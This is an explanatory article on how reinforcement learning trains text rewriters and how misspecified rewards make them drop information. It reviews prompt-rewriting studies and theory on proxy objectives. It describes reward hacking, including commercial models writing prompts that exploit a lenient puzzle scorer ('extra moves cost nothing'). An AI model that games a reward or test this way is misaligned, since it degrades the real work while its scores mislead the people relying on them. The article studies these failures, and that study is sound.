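# How reinforcement learning can make a text rewriter drop information, and what this shows about misspecified rewards

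## How a text rewriter is trained by reinforcement learning

In many systems built on large language models, one model writes text for another to read. A prompt rewriter turns a rough instruction into one that a second model follows better. A search system turns a question into a query, and a recommender summarizes a long viewing history in a paragraph. An agent on a long task keeps notes because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers can train this writing step by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score usually measures how well the second model did its job, not the quality of the text it was given, so that text can lose facts or become unreadable while the score goes up.

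### The pipeline

The arrangement fits on one line:

*x* → *z* → *y* → *R*(*y*)

The rewriter, the model being trained, turns a source text *x* into an intermediate text *z*. A reader model, which may be a language model or a search system, takes *z* and produces the final output *y*. The reader model is "frozen" if training leaves it unchanged. The reward *R*(*y*) is a number, often 1 if *y* matches a known right answer and 0 otherwise. A reward computed from *y* is called a downstream reward, and one computed from *z* is called a direct reward.

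Prompt rewriting is the clearest example. In *PRewrite*, Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024) trained a model to improve instructions such as "Answer the question" for a frozen reader model, which then applied the new instruction to thousands of test items.

In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to turn questions into search queries. Bing fetched pages, and a frozen ChatGPT answered from them. Unlike in many other pipelines, ChatGPT also received the original question, so words missing from the query still reached it.

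User summaries are one of these. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) condensed a user's last 50 activities (films watched, books reviewed, places visited) into a short summary. A frozen model then used only the summary to pick the user's next activity from four options. The summaries were about 74% shorter than the full histories, and the predictions were 12.4% better, so much of what the rewriter dropped had evidently been making the predictions worse.

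Agent memory involves repeated rewriting. In the setting of *InfoMem* (2026), a model reads a long document in chunks, revises its notes as it goes, and then answers from the question and the notes. The same model writes and reads the notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) points out that other designs train a separate manager to compress the context for a fixed executor, which is closer to the work described above.

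### One training step

Reinforcement learning needs only the final score and the rewriter's own word probabilities, so it can train a rewriter where other methods can't. The usual method is to show the model good examples, but these mostly don't exist for intermediate texts. Wu and colleagues point out, for instance, that user histories don't come with reference summaries. Tracing the error in *y* back through the reader model to work out how each word of *z* should change requires access to the reader's internals, and a commercial model behind an interface returns only text. Even with full access, there is no gradient to follow, because both the right-or-wrong score and the words change in discrete steps.

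Suppose the rewriter samples four versions of *z* for the same source. The reader model produces an output from each, and only the output from the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. The update raises the probability of the words in the first version, which scored above average, and lowers the probability of the words in the other three. Training repeats this over thousands of sources.

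The score applies to the whole text, so if version one happened to leave out a date, the update reinforces that omission along with everything else. Only a large number of samples can separate the choices that helped from those that didn't. If all four versions earn the same reward, their differences from the average are zero and the reward changes nothing. The reward therefore doesn't protect a fact that never changes the reader's answer. *InfoMem* describes a similar problem with memory, where a yes-or-no reward on the final answer doesn't distinguish a good set of notes from a poor one when both led to the right answer.

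### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Two algorithms dominate in practice, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). The older is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed to stop a model from changing too much on the strength of one batch of samples. For each token (a word or piece of a word) it takes the ratio *r* of the new probability to the old one and multiplies it by the advantage *A*, which measures how far the result beat expectations. It then maximises

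min( *r*·*A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A* )

With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour was 0 and the best result was 1, this version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 without any clipping or penalty. PPO for language models normally trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward.

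Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model, which is typically about as large as the model in training. It compares each sample with its siblings, as in the example above, and divides by the standard deviation:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are about 1.73 for the text rewarded 1 and −0.58 for each of the others. Every token in a text gets that text's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

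Most recipes add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference, and each token costs roughly

β · ( log probability under the rewriter − log probability under the reference )

where β sets the price. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave several reasons for the term. It keeps the outputs varied and coherent, and it keeps the model in the region where a learned reward can still be trusted. Without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the risk, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward.

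Some papers omit this penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left it out because the reference model did not fit into the memory of two graphics processors. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) omitted it on two programming and arithmetic tasks but used a very small penalty (β = 0.001) for story writing, where training was unstable without it.

The penalty discourages a rewriter from producing gibberish much more than it discourages dropping a fact. This is because gibberish is very improbable under the starting model, while a fluent sentence that lacks one fact is usually quite probable.

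### A small example: PRewrite

Kong and colleagues trained their rewriter, Google's language model PaLM 2-S, using PPO with a KL penalty. In the main experiment, the reader was a frozen copy of the same model. The reward was the task score, with no term for length. The table gives the results when the trained rewriter wrote a single new instruction for each task.

| Task | Words in the instruction, before → after | Score, before → after |
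|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 16 → 14 | 76.9 → 84.5 |
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 38 → 2 | 96.3 → 96.5 |
| Factual questions (NQ) | 3 → 56 | 24.1 → 29.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 → 7 | 29.9 → 52.0 |

Training with the same method and the same kind of reward made the sentiment instruction nineteen times shorter and the instruction for factual questions nearly nineteen times longer. Answers to the factual questions were scored by exact match, so they had to be short and in a fixed style, and the rewriter added a word limit and a worked example. The original sentiment instruction explained at length that the reader should label each sentence positive or negative, and the rewriter reduced it to "sentiment classification".

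That collapse is odd, because the rewriter's standing instructions were to rephrase or add requirements. It also raised the score by only 0.2 points, or about two of the 871 test sentences. This reader model could probably already classify sentiment without the explanation, so the explanation no longer affected the score and the reward did nothing to preserve it. A different reader model might well have needed it.

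### Scores that count matching words

When outputs are longer than a label, the reward needs some notion of a partly right answer. Most of the common metrics count shared words. Take this reference text and a candidate to compare with it:

- Reference: "train leaves Leeds at nine from platform four" (8 words)
- Candidate: "train leaves Leeds" (3 words)

Precision is the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference, here 3 out of 3, or 100%. Recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate, here 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. The candidate contains no mistakes, but it leaves out information the reader needs to catch the train, and precision does not measure omissions.

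F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset, scored answers by both F1 and exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to a reference apart from punctuation and articles. ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, originally measured recall, though many implementations now report an F-score. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, measures precision over single words and longer sequences of words. Precision alone would reward a translator for writing three words it was confident were correct and stopping, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty that Papineni (2002) says "prevents cheating". For the candidate above, the penalty is e^(1 − 8/3), or about 0.19.

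The choice of text that the metric scores matters a great deal. Ma and colleagues added up exact match, F1 and a term for whether the retrieved pages contained the answer, all computed after the query had been used for retrieval. Omissions from the rewrite *z* affect F1 on an answer *y* only when they make the answer worse.

### Compression, omission and drift

A shorter text is not necessarily a poorer one. Take the source sentence "The user is allergic to peanuts and wants a dinner recipe that takes under thirty minutes", and three rewrites of it:

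- **Compression:** "Peanut allergy. Dinner recipe, under 30 min." The text is shorter, and everything in the source is recoverable from it.
- **Omission:** "Dinner recipe, under 30 min." The allergy is gone, and no reader could get it back.
- **Language drift:** "dinner recipe <30 vex vex". Suppose that this particular reader model, for reasons buried in its weights, avoids peanuts whenever it meets "vex vex". The fact survives, but only for that reader.

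Real cases don't always fit neatly into one category. For the question of which film from 2000 features the song "All Star", Ma and colleagues' trained rewriter produced the query "2000 movie "All Star" song". The query drops the grammar but keeps the content, in a style that search engines handle well and people can still read. Kong and colleagues describe a more extreme case in RLPrompt, an earlier system whose prompts were often gibberish. They credit the readability of their own prompts to a more capable rewriter and to the KL penalty. Strictly speaking, their two-word sentiment instruction omits information, because it leaves out the labels "positive" and "negative", but this did no harm on that test.

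### When the score and the goal come apart

The designers of the recipe system want dinners that the user can safely eat, but training optimises a narrower score that they can compute, such as whether the output is a dinner recipe that takes less than thirty minutes. This score is a proxy reward. Every proxy is imperfect, often harmlessly, but a reward is misspecified when the gap between it and the real aim changes which behaviour is best. Under the thirty-minute score, a rewrite that includes the user's allergy and one that omits it score the same. If the designers add a length penalty, which lowers the score for each token or for tokens beyond a limit, the rewrite without the allergy scores higher. A rewriter that learns to drop allergies is then reward hacking, because its behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended objective. The theoretical literature has stricter definitions,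 but these are enough to understand the experiments.

Real rewards have the same structure. Wu and colleagues added a direct reward for brevity to their downstream one:

reward = (1 if the predicted activity is right, otherwise 0) + *w* · min[ *C*, β(*L* − length) ]

*L* is a target length, *C* caps the bonus, and *w* sets the weight. β is a scale factor here, unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Until the bonus reaches its cap, removing any token raises the reward slightly, whatever information the token carried. The reader also chooses among four options, so a summary with no information would still earn the main reward about a quarter of the time by chance. The trained model's summaries nonetheless beat the untrained model's on 16 of 19 further tasks and datasets outside the training reward. One exception was guessing the user's age, where accuracy fell from 0.274 to 0.246. The summaries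 may have dropped clues to age because predicting the next film did not require them, although one small difference is weak evidence for this.

Kong and colleagues also tried other rewards, including a worse proxy based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising the reader model finds the correct answer. Training on it lowered the factual-question score to 12.7, about half of what the untouched instruction had achieved, and the news-topic score from 76.9 to 60.1. Misspecification is the most obvious explanation, but they report only the task scores, so it is hard to rule out that the optimisation went badly and perplexity didn't improve either.

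Information can be lost for reasons unrelated to the reward. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a run in which the requested summary length did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agent fell back on a short fragment of its history and repeated work it had already finished, which raised the average number of turns from 22 to 30. It kept receiving rewards throughout. Someone who watched only the turn count might have added a length penalty, which would not have restored the missing history.

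## A close look at one case: a prompt rewriter for personalised writing

*Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2023) describes an early and unusually detailed example of a rewriter that deletes whole sections while its score goes up. The rewriter learned to edit the prompts of a frozen language model that finished emails, book reviews and Reddit comments in the user's own voice. It removed the summary of the user's past writing, gave almost every email user the same description of their style, and dropped many keywords. The finished texts matched the users' real documents better than before.

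The rewriter, T5-11B, and the reader, PaLM 2, are old models now. But the researchers printed prompts from before and after training, deleted the same sections by hand as a comparison, and included an example where the rewriting did harm.

### The parts of the prompt

Suppose a user has typed the title and first few words of a book review. The system searches the user's past reviews, extracts material from the most relevant ones, and prompts the reader model to finish the new review. The prompt has six parts, and the rewriter can change three of them.

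| Part of the prompt | What it held | Could the rewriter change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Finish the passage in the user voice" | No |
| Immediate context | Title and opening words; for reviews, also the product description | No |
| Summary | Sentences copied from the retrieved documents | Yes |
| Keywords | Words from the retrieved documents, such as "enjoyed" or "characters" | Yes |
| Writing style | Phrases such as "engaging" or "polite" | Yes |
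| Past documents | The retrieved documents themselves | No |

The summary and keywords came from documents that were also in the prompt. But PaLM 2 wrote the style description once for each user from that user's earliest documents, so deleting it could remove information that appeared nowhere else.

The pipeline came from an earlier system that also trained the reader, so that reader could learn to skip off-topic summary sentences. A frozen reader can't learn this, and Li and colleagues expected irrelevant text to distract it. Even before training anything, they therefore had a good reason to want some deletions.

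They tested on 1,227 emails from 53 people, 39,955 book reviews and 22,616 Reddit comments, all by users who did not appear in the training data. They left out documents whose prompts had so few sentences, keywords and style phrases that there was little to rearrange. The remaining prompts had more to cut, so the results may slightly overstate how much cutting helps in general.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

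Training began with a supervised stage, in which the rewriter imitated good examples. Nobody had written any, so Li and colleagues generated them. For each document, they made four versions of each of the three editable lists by shuffling the items and cutting a random number from the end, up to half of the list. Five keywords might become three in a new order. Combining these versions gave 64 prompts (4 × 4 × 4), or 65 with the original. PaLM 2 finished the document from each prompt, and the prompt whose output had the highest BLEU score against the user's real text became the training example.

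These winning prompts scored 20.88 BLEU on email, against 9.59 for the original prompts (on a scale of 0 to 100). But picking the winner required the real document, which the rewriter never receives. After the imitation stage, the rewriter changed very little and scored about the same as before.

The next stage trained the rewriter with PPO, using the BLEU score of PaLM 2's output as the reward. This reward had no term for the length or content of the prompt. The rewriter could now use any word in its vocabulary, so it could add words as well as delete them.

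| | Email | Book reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, original prompt | 9.59 | 5.00 | 13.13 |
| BLEU, imitation only | 9.87 | 5.14 | 13.22 |
| BLEU, reinforcement learning only | 8.62 | 3.53 | 9.62 |
| BLEU, both stages | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |
| Tokens in the prompt, original → both stages | 498 → 428 | 587 → 531 | 531 → 479 |

The prompts became 14% shorter on email and about 10% shorter on the other two datasets. The editable parts must have shrunk by much more, because the prompt lengths include the retrieved documents and other text that the rewriter had to leave alone. ROUGE scores rose too (ROUGE-1 on book reviews went from 25.73 to 34.12), although ROUGE was not part of the reward. This is only partly reassuring, since ROUGE also counts matching words.

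Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage ruined the prompts. One contained the words "boldfont link bold bold bold bold" among T5's placeholder tokens and kept none of the user's keywords or style. The reward was the same as in the successful runs, but the score fell below the original prompt's on all three datasets. Reward hacking would have raised the score, so this failure suggests weak optimisation. Li and colleagues attribute it to the enormous number of possible texts, among which random attempts rarely find a good one.

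The examples did not have to be very good to prevent this. When the researchers chose each one from 4 versions instead of 65, the final scores were nearly the same (12.87, 12.80 and 20.82). The first stage seems to have mostly taught the rewriter to produce text that looked like a prompt.

It may also have nudged the rewriter towards deletion, because every example the rewriter imitated was a reordered or shortened copy of the original. But the examples always kept at least half of each list, so the rewriter must have learned during reinforcement learning to remove whole sections. The only run without imitation collapsed, so how much imitation contributed is unknown.

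### What the rewriter changed

The rewriter dropped the summary on all three datasets. Li and colleagues explain that the summary's sentences came from old documents and that some had nothing to do with the new one.

On book reviews, the rewriter removed the writing style section. On Reddit, it tended to delete words about manner, such as "sarcastic" and "logical", and keep words about interests, such as "likes whiskey". On email, it replaced almost every user's description with the sentence "the author is thorough, and they make the changes they have". Calling the author thorough doesn't distinguish one user from another when nearly everyone gets the same description, and the rest of the sentence means very little.

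The rewriter dropped keywords that seemed unrelated to the topic, repeated important ones, added new ones (an average of 1.8 to 3.0 words per prompt), and sorted the list into the order in which the words were likely to appear in the finished text. It copied many of the added words from the user's opening lines.

This often helped. One Reddit user had started a comment about a grandfather who had died. The rewritten keywords included "granddad", "passed" and "I wish". With the original prompt, PaLM 2 listed things the user might want to discuss, such as a job and a girlfriend. With the rewritten prompt, it wrote about missing the grandfather, as the user had in the real comment.

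Another published success is less convincing. A user had begun a fantasy review, and the last word of the opening was "Drakes". In the real review, this word begins a sentence about the writing of an author the user calls Jessica Drake. The original keywords included "walts" and "walt", after the author of a book the user had reviewed before, and with them PaLM 2 produced text praising "Walts writing". The rewriter deleted both words, repeated "dragon" and added "adventure". PaLM 2 then wrote that "Drakes are the main characters in this series" and described them as fascinating creatures. The new text shares more vocabulary with the real review, which does mention dragons and adventure, but it treats the author's surname as a type of creature, and a score based on matching words hardly penalises that error.

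### Deleting the same sections by hand

A benign explanation for most of the deletions is that the deleted text was making the output worse. Li and colleagues tested this by removing sections from the original prompts by hand, always keeping the retrieved documents. The table gives the BLEU score for each combination.

| Sections kept | Email | Book reviews | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 7.13 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
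| Summary | 8.08 | 2.99 | 4.79 |
| Writing style | 9.15 | 6.03 | 10.50 |
| Keywords | 10.38 | 12.09 | 15.80 |
| Summary and writing style | 7.91 | 2.64 | 8.15 |
| Summary and keywords | 8.80 | 4.59 | 11.61 |
| Keywords and writing style | 9.63 | 10.29 | 16.03 |
| All three (the original prompt) | 9.59 | 5.00 | 13.13 |
| Trained rewriter | 13.18 | 13.07 | 20.59 |

On book reviews, deleting everything except the keywords raised the score from 5.00 to 12.09. The trained rewriter raised it to 13.07, so deletion alone achieved about 88% of that gain. Smaller rewriters with 3 billion and 770 million parameters scored 12.17 and 12.15, only slightly higher than deletion alone.

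Deletion explains much less of the gain on the email and Reddit data. On email, keeping only the keywords achieved 0.79 of the 3.59-point gain, about 22%. On Reddit, the best combination kept the keywords and the writing style and achieved about 39% of the gain, compared with 36% for keywords alone. The rest must have come from finer edits, such as adding new keywords and improving the order. These percentages slightly overstate how well manual deletion works, because they use the best of seven combinations, chosen on the test data.

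The case for removing the summary is strong. Removing it alone added 5.29 points on book reviews and 2.90 on Reddit, and made almost no difference on email. The summary had some value, since on email and Reddit a prompt with only the summary did slightly better than one with none of the three sections. But its sentences came from documents that PaLM 2 still received, so part of its content remained in the prompt.

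A rewriter could also have saved useful facts by moving them from the summary into the keywords. Li and colleagues compared a rewriter that received only the keywords with one that also received the summary. Their BLEU scores were nearly identical: 11.15 and 11.17 on email, 12.93 and 12.90 on book reviews, and 19.75 and 19.45 on Reddit. The summary apparently contained little that could improve the score. One exception was on email, where ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, rose from 18.28 to 19.83 when the rewriter had the summary.

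Removing the style descriptions from the book-review prompts also seems right for PaLM 2, because adding them to the keywords lowered the score from 12.09 to 10.29. Li and colleagues suspect that PaLM 2 could pick up the user's style from the old reviews anyway.

The identical sentence on email is harder to justify, because the system was meant to write like a particular person and the reward favoured a sentence that would have suited anyone. When the researchers took the original keywords, removed the summary and inserted this sentence for everyone, BLEU reached 12.14. This achieved 71% of the full rewriter's improvement, even though the style section held no information about the user. With the individual descriptions that the sentence replaced, BLEU was only 9.63, so by that measure losing them did little harm.

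Li and colleagues think that "thorough" worked as a request for longer text, because the emails were by far the longest documents, at about 3,650 characters on average. This is plausible, since BLEU penalises text that is shorter than the reference. However, PaLM 2's responses on email averaged only 85 tokens, or roughly 65 words, compared with 82 tokens on book reviews. Even if the sentence made the generated emails longer, they were still much shorter than the real ones. The paper doesn't compare response lengths before and after rewriting.

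### A review that got worse

The appendix describes a failure. A user had begun a review of a self-help book by recalling a time of despair (spelled "dispair"). The original prompt had 26 keywords, among them "meaning", "guidance", "ideas" and "happiness". The rewriter kept seven of them:

- **Kept:** provides, based, understanding, secular, power, play, opportunity
- **Added:** dispair, craft
- **Deleted:** meaning, guidance, ideas, happiness and 15 others

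It also removed the summary and the style description. The real review was about how people create meaning in their lives. With the original prompt, PaLM 2 wrote about finding meaning in life and recommended the book to people looking for guidance. With the new prompt, it called the book practical, "not preachy" and worth rereading, which could be said of books on many other subjects.

Of the seven surviving keywords, only "based" appears in the real review. Two of the deleted keywords also appear in it, "meaning" once and "ideas" twice. "Guidance" doesn't, so it was useful for pointing PaLM 2 towards the right subject.

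Li and colleagues call this their main pattern of failure. The rewriter was "conservative" in that it kept only keywords that were very likely to be useful, so it sometimes deleted one that would have helped. The researchers suggest that this comes from a standard difficulty in reinforcement learning, the trade-off between trying new things (exploration) and repeating what has already worked (exploitation). Once a rewriter has found that short lists score well, it rarely writes long ones, so it gets few chances to learn which uncertain keywords are useful.

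A simpler explanation is that deleting keywords can be the best policy under the reward, even when exploration works well. Suppose that a relevant keyword raises the score by one point and an irrelevant one lowers it by one point. If a keyword has a 40% chance of being relevant, keeping it lowers the score by 0.2 points on average, so the best policy is to delete it every time. That policy is wrong for four users out of ten, but further training would not correct it because it already maximises the average score.

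The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the rewriter explored too little, forcing it to try longer lists should bring back words like "meaning". If dropping such words did raise the average reward, only a different reward or more information about the user would help. Li and colleagues did not run an experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

Neither explanation makes this reward hacking, because the deletion presumably lowered the BLEU score in this example too (the paper doesn't give it). The reward penalised the mistake, but such mistakes were too rare or too hard to predict for the rewriter to learn to avoid them. Whether the reward was misspecified depends on what the designers wanted. When scores are averaged, a large improvement for one user can offset a generic review for another, which the second user may not consider fair.

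### Two missing measurements

Li and colleagues counted the words that the rewriter added but not those that it deleted. They also did not measure content recall, the share of facts in the original prompt that can be recovered from the rewritten one. Readers therefore cannot tell how often a deletion removed unique information, such as a trait mentioned only in the style description, and how often it removed information that was also in the retrieved documents.

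No person rated the results either, so the only evidence that the emails improved is word-matching scores against one real document per case. A user might well prefer a text that matches fewer words but sounds more like them, or might notice that all the emails had become "thorough". The experiment also used only one reader model and one kind of task, so it can't show whether a newer model would have made good use of the deleted summary.

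Later work on image generation includes checks that could have helped. In *Text-to-Image Prompt Optimization for Unseen Rewards*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to judge whether a rewritten image prompt had departed from the user's request in its style, objects, attributes, numbers or relations. On a set of 64 difficult prompts, the judge found such changes in five to ten prompts per category (7.8% to 15.6%) for Promptist, an earlier trained rewriter. It found none for Kim and colleagues' own method, RATTPO, which searches for a better prompt each time, with an instruction to preserve the meaning, instead of training a rewriter.

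The check is useful but lenient about additions. For example, one of RATTPO's prompts turned a car on a road into a cream-coloured car in the Mediterranean countryside with olive trees and lavender. The check also covers any change of meaning, so it doesn't measure omission alone.

Kim and colleagues' test of personalisation is closer to what the email case needed. After optimising image prompts for one user's tastes, they scored the images by that user's preferences and by those of nine other users. The gain was 0.197 for the intended user and 0.021 for the others, so the improvement was mostly specific to that user. A similar swap of style descriptions between email users would have changed almost nothing, because nearly all the users had the same description.

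### Prompt rewriters since 2024

Several later systems leave the user's material unchanged and train a model to write instructions or advice to go with it. Kong and colleagues, whose team shares four members with Li's, had already turned to instructions by January 2024. *PRL* (2025) describes a similar set-up, where the reward is the frozen model's performance on the task plus a score for correct formatting.

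In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the advisor, to write advice for each request. A frozen model then received this advice along with the original input. In one test, the advisor had to learn from scores alone how long a review each of five users wanted, from 10 to 1,000 words. After training, it scored 0.94 out of 1. In a second test, on the reading level each user preferred, it was right 99.6% of the time. Through GRPO training, the advisor learned the kind of individual differences that disappeared from the email prompts.

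The reward probably accounts for much of the contrast. Users wanted such different lengths that giving everyone the same sentence could not have scored well. The advisor's task was also easier in one respect, because it was tested on the same five users it was trained on, whereas Li's rewriter had to handle users it had not seen in training. With no hint that length was what mattered, the advisor had reached only 0.749 after five passes through the data, and it needed twenty to reach 0.941. Someone who had stopped early might have blamed the reward when the advisor only needed more training.

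The closest successor to Li's rewriter is TAPR, a prompt rewriter by Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, presented at a workshop in April 2026. They trained small models with GRPO on two equally weighted rewards. The downstream reward scored the reader's answers. For the direct reward, a language model graded the rewritten prompt from 0 to 5 for keeping the meaning of the original instruction and following good prompting practice.

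The instructions often became longer. One rewriter expanded "Answer the question" to 44 words, and accuracy on factual questions rose from 56.3% to 62.2%. Another wrote a 19-word instruction before training and an 11-word one afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 59.2%. The shorter instruction worked better in that case because the longer one included a request for a detailed account of the answering process.

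When Savolainen and colleagues removed the direct reward, the instructions kept their length and content, staying almost the same as the originals, and accuracy was 57.2%. The downstream reward alone was apparently too weak to teach the rewriter much. The researchers also warn that some of the increase in total reward may come from producing what the judge scores highly instead of from better answers.

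They also saw plain training failures. With three different settings, PPO scored 35.9%, 4.0% and 52.1% on the factual questions, all below the score for the untouched instruction, and some runs ended in repeated symbols. In another run, this time with GRPO, a rewriter that was supposed to ask for summaries of news articles produced a prompt that began "Could you tell me a light-hearted, family-friendly joke". The reader then told generic jokes for every article. The prompt had lost the entire task, which no sensible reward would have favoured.

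An imitation stage did not help here, although it had made Li's rewriter work. Accuracy on the factual questions was 55.5% with it and 59.2% without it. The starting model could already follow instructions, so it probably needed this training less.

Savolainen and colleagues also followed Li's team in letting the model rewrite the specific input, in this case the question itself. Across three rewriters and two sets of questions, training lowered accuracy in four of the six comparisons. On school mathematics, for example, accuracy with one rewriter fell from 83.0% to 77.6%. The researchers suggest that rewriting may have lost important information. That can't be the whole explanation, because they tried to keep the original prompt in the text the reader received. A slightly wrong question beside the right one may be enough to confuse the reader. They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller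 differences may be due to chance.

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, October 2026) reports a case in which leaving information out would have greatly reduced the reward. A 9-billion-parameter model read ten attempts by a frozen reader and then wrote one prompt for all further questions. The only reward for a valid prompt was the reader's accuracy, and there was no KL penalty. For a set of block-stacking puzzles, the reader would learn the rules only if the model included them in the prompt. The trained model's prompts raised accuracy by 41.4 percentage points over the standard prompt, and the untrained model's by 17.1. The reader could hardly have solved these puzzles without some version of the rules, so the trained model's prompts must usually have included them. This was helped by a note in the model's instructions that the puzzles were close to impossible without the rules.

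The information a prompt needs also depends on the model reading it. Singhal and colleagues used a model trained with one reader to write prompts for five other readers, on a different set of puzzles, after showing it each new reader's attempts. Average accuracy rose by 12.3 points for a larger model from the same family but fell by 1.7 to 3.4 points for three of the others. Li's rewriter learned what PaLM 2 could do without, but another model may need some of that information.

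The block puzzles also had an accidental flaw in their reward. The scoring program accepted any valid plan, however long, although the task was unclear about whether extra moves were allowed. Two much larger commercial models, which had no training on the task, took advantage of this. Many of their prompts included instructions to take every stack apart and rebuild it from scratch, and one included the phrase "extra moves cost nothing". The trained model never tried this strategy in 50 training steps, although it would have been rewarded, and many of its prompts asked for short plans. When Singhal and colleagues switched to a test that accepted only the shortest plans, the two commercial models lost 23.0 and 20.3 points and the trained model lost 15.9.

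## What theory says about content the reward does not count

In the simplest theoretical model, when a machine optimises a reward, the things the reward leaves out fall to their lowest possible level. For a rewriter, the outcome depends on whether content competes for space and how the reader model uses it.

### Unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, represent the world as a list of numbers called attributes. Each measures something a person values, and more of it is always better. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once that resource is fully used, increasing one means decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy objective that increases with some attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

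They prove (Theorem 1) that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the machine shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other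 two are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

The early transfers in this example were worth making, and a designer who stopped at the right moment would be pleased with the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome in Theorem 1 "may not even be suboptimal". Their Theorem 2 gives conditions under which utility ends up below any chosen level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough.

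### How well the model fits a rewriter

For a rewriter, the shared resource is usually tokens, because the text has a maximum length or the reward penalizes each token. Without a limit or a penalty, removing a fact frees no resource for other content, and the proof fails. But the reader model's attention can also be a shared resource, as the distracting summaries in Li and colleagues' prompts suggest.

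The theoretical model also assumes that the designers choose what the proxy counts. With a downstream reward, what counts depends on the reader model and the training tasks. The reward in effect counted the rules of Singhal and colleagues' block-stacking puzzles, because the reader model needed them. A downstream reward does not count a fact that no training task requires, even if the designers believed that scoring the final answer covered everything.

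In the model, more of an attribute is always better. That isn't true of sentences in a prompt, so the attributes have to stand for results, such as a safe dinner, rather than pieces of text. A missing sentence may suggest that some attribute has fallen, but it doesn't prove it.

How much information the reader can lose depends on the rest of the pipeline. In Ma and colleagues' search system, the reader also received the original question, so a word missing from the query did limited harm. When the reader receives only the rewrite, it can lose a piece of information completely.

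A later analysis, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), predicts degrees of neglect rather than a drop to the minimum. It gives each dimension of quality a distortion index. Under its simplifying assumptions, the dimensions that the evaluation can't score share the lowest index, and the optimiser under-invests in them most. The model also predicts that the optimiser will write too much if scores rise with length but the designers prefer concise text.

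Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. Asawa and colleagues' advisor comes close to this, because it adds advice and leaves the user's input alone. The other is to keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions.

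### The price of a token

The recipe system from earlier shows how a token charge can remove a fact that the reward does count. Suppose that the designers have corrected the score, so that a dinner containing peanuts is now a failure for an allergic user. A success earns 1 and a failure 0. The rewriter summarises each user before anyone knows what the next request will be, and each token costs 0.002. Keeping an item raises the reward if

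(share of tasks where it matters) × (gain when it matters) > (price per token) × (number of tokens)

The allergy note takes 12 tokens and turns a failure into a success in 1% of the training tasks.

| Item in the summary | Tokens | Average gain from keeping it | Cost | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants dinners under 30 minutes | 8 | 0.30 | 0.016 | +0.284 |
| Allergic to peanuts | 12 | 0.01 | 0.024 | −0.014 |
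| Once asked about peanut farming | 12 | −0.02 | 0.024 | −0.044 |

The best policy under this reward drops the allergy note. If an allergic reaction is 50 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the note is really worth 0.5 per task, about twenty times what is lost by including it. But the score is 0 for both an allergic reaction and a dinner that takes too long, so training can't take the difference into account.

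Fairly small changes would make the rewriter keep the note. It would do so if the note mattered in more than 2.4% of tasks, if the penalty were below about 0.0008 per token, or if the score counted this failure 2.4 times as heavily. It might also keep the note if it knew the next request, because the note matters far more often for dinners than for requests in general. The risk of losing needed information is greatest for text written before anyone knows how it will be used, such as user summaries and agents' notes.

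The question about peanut farming, however, leads this reader model to suggest peanut dishes and lowers the success rate by two percentage points, so the rewriter should remove it even if the reward does not penalize tokens.

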